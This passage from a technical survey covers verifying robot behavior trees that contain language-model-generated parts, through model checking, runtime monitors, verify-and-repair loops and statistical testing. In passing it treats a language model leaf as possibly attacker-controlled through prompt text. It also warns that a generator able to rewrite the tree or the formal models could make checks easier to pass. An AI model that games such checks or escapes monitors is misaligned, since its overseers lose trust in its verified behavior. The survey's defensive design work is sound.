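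These tests covered only whole-number inputs in a small range. In a separate model that included aircraft movement, the network gave advice and the checker tested the distance between aircraft only every six seconds. A collision between checks could go undetected, so Serbinowska and colleagues say this result cannot support any claim that ACAS Xu is correct.

For larger networks, the paper proposes replacing the table with a contract. A specialized tool would first prove a property of the network alone, such as "if the other aircraft is close on the left, the advice is never to turn left". The model checker would then use only this property, not the network's exact advice, so it would have to consider all the advice the contract permits.

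### A language model as an arbitrary choice

No table can list a language model's reply to every prompt. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000. The same prompt may also produce different replies, and the provider may later replace the model. No existing tool can prove a useful contract for a language model either.

The remaining contract is the weakest, and guarantees only that the leaf returns some action from a finite list, not which one. For the grid drone, the list would be the four directions and "stay". Ordinary software has to read the reply and replace anything not on the list with "stay". If the reply includes a number, such as a speed, the software also has to limit it to a fixed range.

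BehaVerify already supports such free choices. Five possible actions multiply the number of states by at most five, so the resulting tree model can be easier to check than one with a large table. Because the checker tries every action at every tick, a safety proof holds for any language model in that leaf, including one that an attacker controls through text in the prompt.

The drawback is that the model checker no longer assumes any competence. Suppose a language model replaces the network on the 10 by 10 grid, the free squares are all connected, and the goal is on one of them:

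| Design | Never enters an obstacle | Always reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | no | no |
| Language model, then a check that the next square is free | yes | no |
| The same, with a route planner that takes over after 50 ticks | yes | yes, within 127 ticks |

Without the check, the language model might choose a blocked direction, so the proof fails. The check prevents this for every possible reply. It has to run after the reply because a language model can take seconds to answer and, outside this simple grid, the path may be blocked by then.

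The check doesn't guarantee that the drone reaches its goal, since the language model might answer "stay" forever. The last design solves this as Sprague and Ögren's tree does. A counter on the blackboard starts with each new goal, and after 50 ticks the tree ignores the language model and follows a conventional route planner. The grid has 78 free squares, so the shortest route takes at most 77 moves, and adding the first 50 ticks gives the limit of 127. The proof relies on the planner and the counter being correct, in which case the language model can shorten the trip but can't prevent the drone from arriving.

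The weaker AG EF property, that the drone can always reach its goal, holds even without the planner. But it is of little use here because the language model may never make the choices that lead there.

Arbitrary choice also makes it impossible to prove anything about a gate that is itself a language model. For the gate in Kelley's password experiment, the checker would find a run in which the model lets an attack through. Kelley's test results suggest that this is rare for most of the models, but a proof about the tree can't use those results. A guarantee requires the safety gate's condition to be ordinary code, with the language model behind it.

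Designers could add probabilities to the model, so that a rare mistake counts less than a common one. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* gives an upper bound on the expected number of steps for a robot that sometimes falls back to an earlier stage of a task. If the task has N stages and each step goes forward with probability p, the bound is N/pᴺ. With five stages and a probability of 90 percent, that is about 8.5 steps. But the bound assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of success. The network with 99.95 percent accuracy broke this assumption by repeating its one mistake on every tick. A language model may also repeat a mistake when it gets the same question again.

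The finite list must also cover everything the language model can do, including running commands on the robot's computer or writing to the blackboard if the leaf allows it. If the model can rewrite the tree, no list of actions for one leaf is enough.

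## What can be checked while the tree is running?

A runtime monitor is a program that reads events from the running robot and checks them against a formal property. Unlike a model checker, it needs no list of everything a language model might do, because it checks what the robot does. It works the same way whether a person, a neural network or a language model chose the action. However, it can check only what has happened so far in the current run.

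### From a formula to a monitor

After each event, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- *violated*: the property fails however the run continues
- *satisfied*: the property holds however the run continues
- *undecided*: both outcomes are still possible.

Leucker (2025), in *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems*, describes a standard way to build such a monitor from an LTL formula:

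1. A program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the infinite runs on which the formula holds. It does the same for the formula's negation.
2. The program tests each state of both automata. A state is live if the automaton can still accept some infinite run from there.
3. The events so far lead each automaton to a set of possible states. If the formula's automaton has no live state left, the verdict is "violated". If the negation's automaton has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "undecided".
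4. The program works out these sets in advance, combines the two automata into one machine with a verdict for each state, and removes redundant states.

In the worst case, the size of this machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. But the program builds the machine before the robot starts, and during the run each event only moves it from one state to the next.

Take the gate property G (check fails → X not flying), which means that one tick after a failed battery check, the drone is no longer flying. Its monitor needs three states. It starts in "clear", and a failed check moves it to "stop due". If the drone is flying at the next tick, the monitor moves to "broken" and stays there. Here it reads five events, one per tick:

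| Tick | Battery check | Flying at the end of the tick | Monitor's state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | yes | clear | undecided |
| 2 | fails | yes | stop due | undecided |
| 3 | fails | no | stop due | undecided |
| 4 | fails | yes | broken | violated |
| 5 | succeeds | no | broken | violated |

The drone is allowed to be flying at tick 2 because the property gives it one tick to stop. At tick 4, a second leaf that flies the drone, and has no gate, has restarted the flight. Stopping at tick 5 doesn't change the verdict. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) proves that the verdicts "violated" and "satisfied" are final.

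This monitor can never return "satisfied", because the drone could always break the rule later. Its verdict stays "undecided" for as long as the gate works.

### What a finite run can settle

Whether a monitor can ever reach a final verdict depends on the property. These are the possibilities if the monitor receives every relevant signal but knows nothing about how the robot works:

| Property | Formula | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
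|---|---|---|---|
| The drone never flies on a low battery | G p | yes | no |
| The drone lands sooner or later | F p | no | yes |
| The drone keeps returning to its charger | G F p | no | no |
| Every low battery eventually leads to a landing | G (p → F q) | no | no |
| Every low battery leads to a landing within 30 ticks | the same with a deadline | yes | no |

No finite period of monitoring can settle whether a drone will always keep returning to its charger, because it may stop after a hundred returns or come back after a week away. For such properties, Fischer (2025) proposes replacing the verdict with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*. The prediction eventually becomes correct, and from then on the confidence grows without limit. This could help an operator judge whether a task is making progress, but a safety gate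 needs a definite answer before the action starts.

Adding a deadline turns the fourth property into the fifth, which a monitor can refute after 30 ticks. But the designer has to choose a deadline long enough to avoid false alarms and short enough that an alarm still comes in time to help.

A monitor also can't check the CTL property that the drone can always still reach its goal, because a single run doesn't show which other futures were possible. Checking that property still requires a model checker.

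Missing signals also limit the verdicts. Bollig gives several examples of errors that the monitor cannot observe directly. The monitor can still infer such an error, though perhaps after a long delay, if a visible signal always follows it and never appears without it. If the visible events are the same with and without the error, no monitor can detect it. Suppose the tree reports an action as halted while the motor is still turning. A monitor that reads only the tree's messages receives the same events as if the motor had stopped, so it also needs a speed sensor.

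*Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases. One means that the property's status is unknown and the monitor will never be able to report a violation. This verdict could tell an operator that the monitor lacks a signal, so the operator doesn't assume that the gate is working.

### Monitoring the messages around the tree

Colledanchise and colleagues connect their monitors to the messages between the tree and the rest of the robot's software. In their formal model, each leaf calls a skill, and the skill sends requests to components such as the battery reader or the navigation program. Every node, skill and component is a state machine, and they communicate through channels. Inside the tree, sender and receiver act at the same moment, so the same inputs always produce the same behavior. Between the tree, the skills and the components,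 a channel holds one message until the receiver collects it, so the order in which these programs act can vary.

Their property language, SCOPE, describes the messages on these channels. One property requires that whenever the battery reader successfully reports a charge to the battery skill, the charge is at least 20 percent. SCOPE can also set deadlines in ticks. A second property requires that if the robot is driving to its destination and the reported charge is 30 percent or less, the navigation program receives the command to go to the charger within a fixed number of ticks.

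The monitor for the 20 percent rule enters an error state at the first reading below 20. The deadline monitor starts a countdown when it receives a low reading during the drive and lowers the count by one at every tick. The command to go to the charger ends the countdown. If the count reaches zero first, the monitor reports an error. Colledanchise and colleagues leave generating these monitors automatically to later work.

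They tested the monitors by causing three violations:

- In simulation, they set the battery level to 10 percent by hand, and the monitor for the 20 percent rule reported it.
- Also in simulation, they changed the code of the battery skill so that it returned success down to 20 percent instead of 30. The monitor with the deadline reported an error.
- On R1, a real humanoid robot on wheels, someone with a joypad kept driving the robot away from its charger. The monitor reported a violation when the charge had fallen to 19 percent.

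The changed battery skill was a gate that tested the wrong condition. The tree was unchanged, so a proof that assumed the skill used the right threshold would not have revealed the error. The monitor detected the error because it compared the battery reading with the command that should have followed.

In all three tests, the monitor only reported the violation. The alarm at 19 percent came after the robot had broken the rule. The monitored limit needs a margin, like a gate's threshold, so that the alarm leaves time for a response.

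Although these monitors are outside the tree, they still depend on its ticks. The battery reader sends a value only when a tick reaches the battery condition. In a tree like Ingrand's drone controller, where a node with memory skips the battery check, the monitor would receive no more readings, and its verdict would stay "undecided" while the battery ran down. Similarly, if a leaf blocks the whole tree, the ticks stop, and so does the countdown. A monitor that has to detect these faults needs its own connection to the battery sensor and its own clock.

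### A monitor that the tree can consult

*Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues, 2024) puts the monitor inside the tree, so that the tree can respond to its verdict. The user writes an LTL formula, chooses where in the tree to use the monitor, and specifies what the tree does for each verdict. An existing program, LTL2BA, translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, and BehaVerify turns the automaton into Python or C code. This code tracks the states the automaton could be in and reports a violation when none remains. The tree can then reset the monitor, which would otherwise keep reporting the same violation forever.

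Serbinowska and colleagues had verified the controller of a drone in a simulated neighborhood, assuming that the drone moves at most one grid square at a time. When they let it fly faster, it violated its safety and liveness requirements, so they added two monitors. The first reports a violation if the planned move would end on an obstacle. The second reports one if the drone is about to reverse direction, because it could then go back and forth forever. The drone normally moves two squares, but after either report it moves only one.

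The tree can prevent a collision this way because the monitor checks the planned move before the drone carries it out. A monitor that checked only the drone's current position would report the collision after it had happened.

Serbinowska and colleagues compared their monitors with ones generated by Copilot, a NASA tool. They ran each simulation 10,000 times, with 1,000 attempted moves per run, on grids from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50. The two kinds of monitor took similar amounts of time, but Copilot's monitor for reversals reported each violation one step late, after the drone had already turned back. This delay is documented and did not affect Copilot's obstacle monitor. The generated Python code can combine monitors from both tools.

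They had also planned to test NuRV, whose monitors include a model of the system. These monitors can sometimes predict a violation well in advance, for example when the robot no longer has enough charge to reach its charger. But the smallest file NuRV produced was 26 megabytes, compared with 582 kilobytes for BehaVerify's largest.

BehaVerify can also translate the monitor for nuXmv, which then checks the tree and the monitor as one system. nuXmv proved that the drone with its monitors never enters an obstacle. Without the obstacle monitor, it found a run that ends in a crash, and without the other monitor, it found a run in which the drone goes back and forth forever. The proof that the drone always reaches its goal took about 25 minutes on the easiest grid, and Serbinowska and colleagues did not complete it for any other. The 2026 release of BehaVerify generates Python code that can run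 on robots that use ROS.

A monitor inside the tree runs only when it gets a tick. Suppose a designer puts one next to the battery measurement in Ingrand's drone controller. During the flight to the charging station, the tree would skip the monitor along with the battery checks, and the last verdict would still be "undecided" when the battery became critical. When the monitor next got a tick, it would treat the new event as directly following the last one it read, even if a minute had passed, so a formula about the "next tick" would no longer mean what the designer intended.

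A monitor of the robot's general state therefore belongs near the root, where every tick reaches it. A monitor of planned moves has to run after the planning and before the move, on every route to the move. This makes it a safety gate, so the designer can check its position with the guard formula. Model checking can also reveal a misplaced monitor, but, as with gates, only if the property refers to the drone and its battery rather than to the monitor's verdict.

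### Running the verified model itself

A monitor can check a program that differs from the verified model, but it cannot remove the difference. Ingrand avoids most of this difference by running the model itself on the robot, using an engine called Hippo. His tool generates the model in Fiacre, a formal language for processes with timing.

The model used for proofs and the version that runs on the robot differ only in their leaves. In the model, a condition can succeed or fail at any time, and an action can also return "running", so the model checker explores every outcome. On the robot, the same leaves call C or C++ functions that read sensors and start movements. If those functions return only what the model allows, every run on the robot is also a run of the model, so a proof that covers all the model's runs covers the robot's too.

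A monitor in this system is another Fiacre process that runs in parallel with the tree. In Ingrand's video game example, one process detects triple mouse clicks and a second flags those that take less than 50 milliseconds, which suggests that the player is using a cheating device. A monitor for a safety gate could similarly start a timer when the battery check fails and enter an error state if the flight has not stopped within 200 milliseconds. Because it is a separate process, it runs regardless of which branch the tick is in. The developer decides what happens in the error state, so the monitor can also start a response.

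Ingrand suggests using such monitors for trees whose models are too large to check in advance. In his drone experiments, he introduced random battery and localization faults, and the drone landed as intended. He considers Hippo's overhead negligible, partly because the engine has only about 1,100 transitions to manage in the drone's model.

Hippo replaces the program that runs the tree, so it doesn't give the robot a second, independent barrier. The monitors that Colledanchise and colleagues built can read messages but not block them, and Serbinowska and colleagues point out that the tree has no way to respond to a violation. Ingrand nevertheless describes this system as a "safety bag", an independent barrier between the tree and the robot.

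### Blocking and stopping actions

*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that can intervene. It works with ROS 2, the newer version of ROS, and handles ROS 2 actions, which are long-running jobs such as driving to a point or moving an arm. The monitor isn't specific to behavior trees, but a tree's leaves can use these actions to do their work. To start an action, a client such as a leaf sends a goal to a server, which accepts or rejects it. While the job runs, the server sends feedback, and the client can send a cancel request.

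The monitor sits between the client and the server. It sends each message to a separate program that checks the property, and then waits for the verdict. What it can still prevent depends on when the violation appears:

| Message that violates the property | What the monitor does | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| request to start | rejects it without contacting the server | the action never starts |
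| server's acceptance | cancels the goal and tells the client it was rejected | the action may start briefly |
| feedback or status during the action | tries to cancel the goal and withholds the message | the action continues until the cancellation takes effect |
| final result | reports the goal as aborted | none, because the action is over |

Withholding feedback would not by itself stop the robot, because the server keeps working whether or not the client receives its messages. The monitor can also withhold a cancel request, so a badly written rule could prevent the tree from stopping an action. Designers should normally exempt cancel requests from these rules.

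Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested the monitor on a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Its driving and arm software work independently, and neither knows enough about the other to prevent conflicts. They set three rules:

- Driving may start only if the arm is in one of two safe positions.
- While the robot is driving, the monitor rejects new arm movements.
- While the robot is driving, the monitor rejects requests to open the gripper.

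In one test, the robot was carrying a box five meters across the floor when, two meters in, it received a request to open its gripper. It dropped the box without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and continued driving. In the other test, the monitor rejected an arm movement in the same way. Neither test included an attempt to start driving with the arm in an unsafe position.

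The rules can also let the robot drive while its arm unfolds. Suppose the arm receives a command to unfold, and a request to drive arrives before the arm has visibly moved. Driving may start because the arm is still in a safe position, and the second rule doesn't stop the unfolding because it rejects only new movements. Another rule could prevent this by forbidding the robot to start driving while an arm movement is active. Paltrinieri and Ferrando mention a related danger that such a rule would miss, in which the robot has completed a grasp and is still holding a fixed handle when it starts to drive.

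Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured the delay using very short computing jobs and a checker that approved every message. Monitoring added a median of about 5 milliseconds per job for the shortest jobs and 17 for the longest, which sent more and larger feedback messages. In 17 milliseconds, the person walking toward the saw would cover only 2.5 centimeters, in addition to the 1.2 meters from the other delays. But the benchmark ran one job at a time. All messages to the checker share a single connection, so on a busy robot the message that should stop the saw might have to wait for others. The figures also don't show how quickly the monitor can stop an action, because the benchmark didn't test cancellation. Paltrinieri and Ferrando plan to test that and simultaneous goals next.

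Opening the gripper takes effect almost at once, so only a check before the action starts can keep the robot from dropping the box. A monitor can still cancel a drive or a flight partway through, if the server's stopping code works.

A tree normally handles a rejected goal like any other failure and may try the next option, so the monitor's rule for the faulty saw tree has to cover both speeds.

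## Can each generated plan be verified before it runs?

A runtime monitor detects a fault only after the robot has started to act. A model checker can find the same fault before the first tick, and its counterexample can help the language model write a better tree. This leads to a loop with four steps:

1. *Generate*: a language model writes a tree from the request.
2. *Translate*: ordinary software turns the tree into a formal model, with rules for the leaves and the environment.
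3. *Check*: a model checker tests every required property.
4. *Repair*: if a property fails, the language model gets the counterexample and writes a new tree, which goes back to step 2.

The robot runs a tree only if every property holds. If the loop reaches its limit on attempts or time, the software has to reject the last tree, even if the checker ran out of time.

### Three attempts at a spraying robot

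Suppose a farmer tells a robot: "Make sure nobody is in the row, refill the tank and spray." A developer has already written two properties for this robot:

- AG (spraying → row clear): the robot never sprays while someone is in the row.
- EF spraying: the robot can spray.

In the model, people may enter or leave the row between any two ticks. Refilling can take several ticks, or succeed at once if the tank is full. The language model's first tree follows the order of the request:

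```
Sequence with memory
├── Condition: row clear
├── Action: refill tank
└── Action: spray row
```

The checker finds a two-tick counterexample. At the first tick, the row is clear, and the robot starts refilling. Before the second tick, someone walks into the row. The sequence resumes at the refilling action, which succeeds, and the robot starts spraying.

The language model gets this run and adds another check just before the spraying:

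```
Sequence with memory
├── Condition: row clear
├── Action: refill tank
├── Condition: row clear
└── Action: spray row
```

That run is now impossible, but the checker finds another. At the first tick the tank is full and the row is clear, so the robot starts spraying. Someone walks in, and at the second tick the sequence resumes spraying without checking the row.

The third tree has the check in a reactive sequence:

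```
Sequence with memory
├── Action: refill tank
└── Reactive sequence
    ├── Condition: row clear
    └── Action: spray row
```

The check now runs on every tick during spraying, so the sprayer halts if someone enters the row. Both properties hold if the sprayer stops within that tick.

The second attempt failed because a counterexample shows only one run, and a language model can prevent that run without removing its cause. Each new tree therefore has to be checked against all the properties again. The second property is needed because a model could satisfy the first by leaving out the spraying.

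A language model may not be able to use a raw counterexample. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers. Its software first analyzes the formal result and briefly summarizes it in ordinary language. Separate messages for syntax errors identify the faulty part and the rule it breaks.

### Checking the program that the robot will run

Yang, Ward and colleagues built such a loop for robot programs in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024). The language model writes a program for the task using a given list of functions. Some of these functions read a sensor and return true or false, and others make the robot act.

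Software then parses the program and converts each part into a small automaton, using a fixed rule for each programming construct it supports. It joins these automata into one for the whole program, without using a language model at any step.

The model of the environment has one state for every combination of sensor values and a transition from each state to every state, including itself. With three sensors, that makes 8 states and 64 transitions. A pedestrian can therefore appear or disappear at any step, so a proof doesn't depend on assumptions about how pedestrians move.

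In one demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote programs for a wheeled outdoor robot that had to turn right at an intersection. The rule was G (pedestrian → X no driving command), which means the robot must not send a driving command in the step after it sees a pedestrian. One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. It failed the check, and the model checker returned a run in which a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. Another program for the same task passed.

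In the other demonstration, a robot had to fetch a backpack from a lounge and could ask for help only if both a person and the backpack were in the room. In the counterexample for one program, the first person says no and leaves with the backpack, and the robot then asks the next person to hand it over. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary testing would have been unlikely to find this case. Both programs have the same fault as a gate that checks only once.

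### When verified parts make a safe whole

Checking a long mission as a whole can take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues therefore give a theorem that a sequence of plans is safe if each plan obeys the rule by itself and no switch between plans breaks it.

The condition on switches is easy to overlook. Two plans that each obey the pedestrian rule can break it when run in sequence, for example if the first ends just as a pedestrian appears and the second begins with a driving command.

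Even with both conditions, the theorem is reliable only for rules whose violations can always be detected by looking at two consecutive steps. All the rules in the experiments are of this kind, but "after a battery alarm, the drone never takes off again" is not. The alarm could go off during one plan, which then lands the drone, and the next plan could wait a moment and take off. Each plan obeys the rule on its own, and so does the switch from landing to waiting, but the full sequence breaks it. The proof doesn't catch this because it assumes that nothing happened before the second plan.

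A designer can solve the problem by storing the alarm in a variable and checking the second plan from every possible starting value. The plan then fails the check when the alarm is already set. The same precaution applies to verified behavior tree branches that share a blackboard.

### Training on plans that pass

Yang and colleagues also used the verification results to train the language model. They generated several programs for each driving task, kept those that satisfied all the rules, and fine-tuned the model on them. This took 100 examples and less than five minutes on one A100 graphics processor, and nobody had to label the data.

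Fine-tuning raised the probability of generating a compliant program on new driving tasks by more than 50 percent, to nearly 100 percent. Including a single example in the prompt, without any training, worked about as well. The fine-tuned model also improved by an average of 30 percent on tasks for an indoor robot and a robot dog, which had different functions and rules.

Fewer programs then fail the check, but each one still needs to be checked. The training rewards only what the rules cover, so the filter should also test whether the program can complete its task.

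### When a language model writes the specification too

In those experiments, a person wrote the rules in temporal logic, which most farmers don't know. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin have one language model write the mission plan and another write the specification, both from the same request. The models work separately so that neither copies the other's mistakes. At first, the software compares only the number of tasks in each output.

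The plan is an XML file structured as a behavior tree. Fixed code converts it into Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. Other software generates sample runs that satisfy the specification, and a third language model, from a different company, judges whether they match the request. If the model rejects them, the specification goes back for correction. Once the model approves them, SPIN checks the plan against the specification. If SPIN finds a violation, the plan is sent back.

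Zuzuárregui and Carpin used Claude Sonnet 4 for the plan and the specification and GPT-5 as the judge, with at most ten retries per mission. They ran 14 missions five times each. An attempt succeeded if the three models agreed, SPIN verified the plan and the result matched the user's intent, and 63 of the 70 attempts did. The two weakest missions each succeeded in two of five attempts. One was a request for samples in the north, center and east of an orchard, and the other was a loosely worded request with nested conditions.

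The specifications use *co-safe* LTL, a part of LTL in which a finite run can show that a formula holds. It includes "next", "until" and "eventually" but not "always". A typical formula requires the robot to drive to the northernmost tree, take its temperature and then, depending on the reading, measure carbon dioxide or take a thermal picture. SPIN therefore checks the order of the tasks and the choice between branches.

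Most safety gates need the "always" operator to express rules such as "whenever the robot sprays, the row is clear". Co-safe LTL can't express that rule. It can express "no spraying until a check has succeeded", but this weaker rule can't distinguish the first spraying tree from the corrected one.

A specification based only on what the farmers asked for would contain no safety gates, because none of them included conditions in their requests. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the field's dimensions, but the plan would still have taken the robot out of the field. A mission to plant 300 feet counts as successful in all five attempts. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission. A developer would have to write the gates once for the robot, like the two properties for the sprayer.

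### When the checker reads only a translation

In both systems, fixed code translates the plan the robot will use. The farm robot needs one more step, because separate software turns the XML file into the behavior tree that runs. A bug in either converter could make the tree differ from the model SPIN checked, but no language model has to interpret the plan.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, tested the alternative. The plans came from PlanBench, a set of planning problems, and were in ordinary language. A language model translated each plan into a formal model and its goal into an LTL formula. NuSMV, the model checker from which nuXmv developed, then tested whether the plan reaches the goal. For comparison, the same language models also judged the plans directly:

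| Language model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | direct judgment | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgment | 0% | 99.6% |

The missing verdicts come from translations that NuSMV could not read. If they counted as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV would be about 89 percent. The translation method also took GPT-5 about three times as long as direct judgment.

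NuSMV can check a model correctly and still produce a wrong result about the plan, because the model may not match the plan. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's formal model passed the check although it didn't fully reflect the plan.

The test was also a poor way to show the benefit of model checking, because each plan was a fixed list of actions with known effects and so had only one possible run. A behavior tree in a changing environment has many possible runs, and a language model that judges the tree directly can easily miss one. A tree also has an exact structure, so ordinary code can translate it for the model checker.

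### Checking as far as the map goes

A robot in an unfamiliar house may not know enough about its surroundings to check a whole plan in advance. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, which checks and runs a program in segments.

The language model writes the program in a small language designed for the robot. A compiler first checks for mistakes such as unknown words, missing parameters or a navigation command before the mapping software has started. The verifier then checks each instruction in order against the current map. A movement must not cause a collision, a destination must be reachable, and an object to be grasped must be within the arm's reach.

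If an instruction leads into an unmapped area, the verifier pauses. The robot carries out the part of the plan that has passed verification and drives to the nearest reachable point on the known map. It updates the map there, and verification continues. The verifier also pauses at a branch that depends on something the robot has not yet observed, such as whether there is a bottle on the table. If the verifier finds an error, the language model gets a message with the cause and rewrites the rest of the plan.

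Nie and colleagues tested VeBot with five language models, from the small Qwen-8B to GPT-4o, and allowed up to five repairs per task. With every model, VeBot succeeded on more than 88 percent of 35 simulated tasks, while the best competing method reached 57 percent. On a real robot in a single room, its success rate on 15 tasks ranged from 80 percent with Qwen-8B to 93 percent with GPT-4o. A task counted as successful if the program ran without errors or failures, so these figures don't measure how often the robot did what the user meant.

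VeBot checks a plan against the map as it stands at the time of the check. If someone then steps in front of the robot, the verdict no longer applies, and Nie and colleagues leave such changing environments to future work. Because plans are checked in segments, the robot also starts acting before anyone knows whether the rest of the plan is possible. It might pick up a pan of hot oil and only then discover that the way to the sink is blocked. For such tasks, each segment should end in a state where the robot can safely stop.

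### Has anyone connected generated trees to a tree checker?

No published system appears to check LLM-generated behavior trees with a model checker built for them, such as BehaVerify or BT2Fiacre. The farm planner comes close, but it uses a general model checker and checks the order of tasks rather than tick-by-tick execution.

*Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer still. It uses a language model to convert a state machine into a behavior tree, or the reverse. NuSMV then checks whether the result behaves like the original, for example whether it can reach the same actions and adds no new sequences of important actions. If a check fails, the language model receives the errors and tries again.

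Three language models each performed 600 conversions in each direction. Between 94 and 98 percent of the generated trees passed on the first attempt, and the rest all passed after an average of about 2.2 retries. Without step-by-step conversion rules in the prompt, only 31 to 39 percent passed on the first attempt. Older converters that use fixed rules instead of a language model were right every time, but they accept only one input format, while a language model can also read a table or a picture.

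This check compares two controllers and tests no safety rule. An equivalent tree has a working gate if the state machine has one, but a tree without a gate also passes if the state machine lacks one. The result also depends on how equivalence is defined. When Zhang and colleagues convert a tree into a state machine, they assume that a sequence resumes at its running child. If the original tree has a reactive gate, the state machine would check it only once, and a comparison based on the same assumption would miss the difference.

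*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete repair loop for behavior trees used in training. The trees give a learning program its rewards and determine which actions it may try at each stage, but they don't control a robot. The structure of the tree is fixed, and ChatGPT-5 fills in the subtasks, the permitted actions and the conditions, such as when a door counts as open. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, searches for a run of limited length that breaks the specification. Any such run goes into ChatGPT-5's next prompt.

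Potteiger and colleagues also guard against conditions that pass trivially. A condition that is always true would satisfy the rule that a subtask is complete whenever the whole task is, so Z3 must also find several runs in which the condition never becomes true.

Much of what a direct connection needs already exists. BehaVerify can import a tree's structure from a JSON file and export a skeleton in its own language. Serbinowska and colleagues explain that the user then has to add the variables, the behavior of each leaf and the properties to check. Writing these by hand for every generated tree would be too slow.

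But a robot's skills stay the same from one tree to the next. If a developer added a formal model of each skill to a contract like the one Salfity and colleagues use, software could assemble the model for any tree built from those skills. The developer could also reuse the environment model and the general safety properties. The language model would write only the tree, so it couldn't make the check easier to pass by changing the formal models or the safety properties.

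### Test runs instead of a proof

Without a formal model, a developer can test a generated plan many times and analyze the results statistically. Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023) proposed this approach at Siemens in *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*. Their language model arranges ready-made movements, called motion primitives, in a graph that determines which one comes next. Each primitive has a certificate that tests whether the robot ended up where the primitive should have taken it. A run succeeds only if it finishes and every certificate holds.

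If N independent runs all succeed, the developer can claim a success rate of at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. For example, if the true rate were below 95 percent, the probability of 100 successes in a row would be less than 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. After 100 straight successes, the developer can therefore be 99.4 percent confident that the rate is at least 95 percent.

Benton and colleagues obtained this result for a simulated robot that explored a grid and then went back and forth between a goal and its starting point. Another 2,000 runs succeeded. For a real arm that scooped sand from one container into another, 59 successful runs gave 95 percent confidence that the success rate was at least 95 percent.

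A rate of 95 percent still allows one failure in 20 runs, and stronger claims need many more tests:

| Successful runs without a failure | Minimum success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

A fault that appears in one run in a thousand has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in 100 tests. The calculation also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. The people testing the arm placed the containers at random distances from a fixed point, so the result may not hold for containers elsewhere in the room. The certificates cover where each movement ends, but not whether the robot came too close to someone on the way.

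Tests on the real robot include its actual sensors, delays and motors, whose faults a proof about a formal model may miss. Developers can use model checking to verify the logic of the gate and tests to check the assumptions behind it.

### Is there time to check every tree?

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a language model took 60 to 70 seconds for each conversion. A smaller local model on an ordinary PC took about two minutes. BehaVerify took 87 seconds to prove the height limit of Ingrand's drone. After the reactive rewrite, the proof took half a second. Translating the file added about a second. The experiments used different trees and computers, but checking a tree of this size can take far less time than writing it.

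A farmer planning the day's work can wait for the loop to finish, even if it needs five attempts. If the language model takes 65 seconds per attempt and the loop checks one property each time, five attempts would take about five and a half minutes with the rewritten drone, almost all of it for the language model. They would take almost 13 minutes with the original drone, more than half of it for the checker.

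Repeatedly verifying and repairing a plan can become impractical when the formal model is large. Ingrand's tools took 96 minutes just to build the states for the Nav2 tree, and a repaired tree may need a new model each time. A developer can keep the checks short by checking the most important safety properties first and by using rough values, such as three battery levels instead of a hundred, as long as values are rounded in the safe direction.

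Waiting for a verified plan is harder once the robot is moving. Even when the check takes only half a second, a single attempt takes more than a minute, and a drone in the air uses up battery the whole time. It needs a verified tree that keeps it safe while the language model and the checker work on the next one.

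## Does the gate test the right condition?

A proof can show that a robot never sprays unless "row clear" is true. It does not show that this is the rule the farmer wants, or that "row clear" is true only when nobody is in the row. A model checker cannot test either assumption because it has no access to the farmer's intentions or the real field. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong on every run, but a sensor may be right a thousand times before it misses someone.

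### One sentence, two rules

Suppose a hospital tells a cleaning robot: "Do not enter a room while people are present." In LTL, this could restrict the moment of entry or the whole stay:

- *Entry rule*: G (people in room and robot outside → X robot outside)
- *Presence rule*: G (people in room → robot outside)

Neither rule implies the other:

| What happens | Entry rule | Presence rule |
|---|---|---|
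| The robot drives into an occupied room, and the people stay | violated | violated |
| The robot enters an empty room, and someone comes in later | holds | violated |
| Between two ticks, the last person leaves by another door and the robot enters | violated | holds |

The robot cannot guarantee that it will follow the presence rule, even though that rule looks safer, because anyone can walk in. If the environment model allows for that, the checker rejects every tree in which the robot enters a room. A workable rule must specify what the robot does when someone arrives, such as stopping within one tick. The original sentence doesn't specify whether the robot should stop, leave or carry on cleaning.

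The choice of rule also affects how often the gate must check. A single check at the door can satisfy the entry rule, but stopping when someone comes in requires a check on every tick. If a language model writes only the entry rule, the checker can approve a tree that keeps the robot cleaning after a patient walks in.

### How often language models get the meaning right

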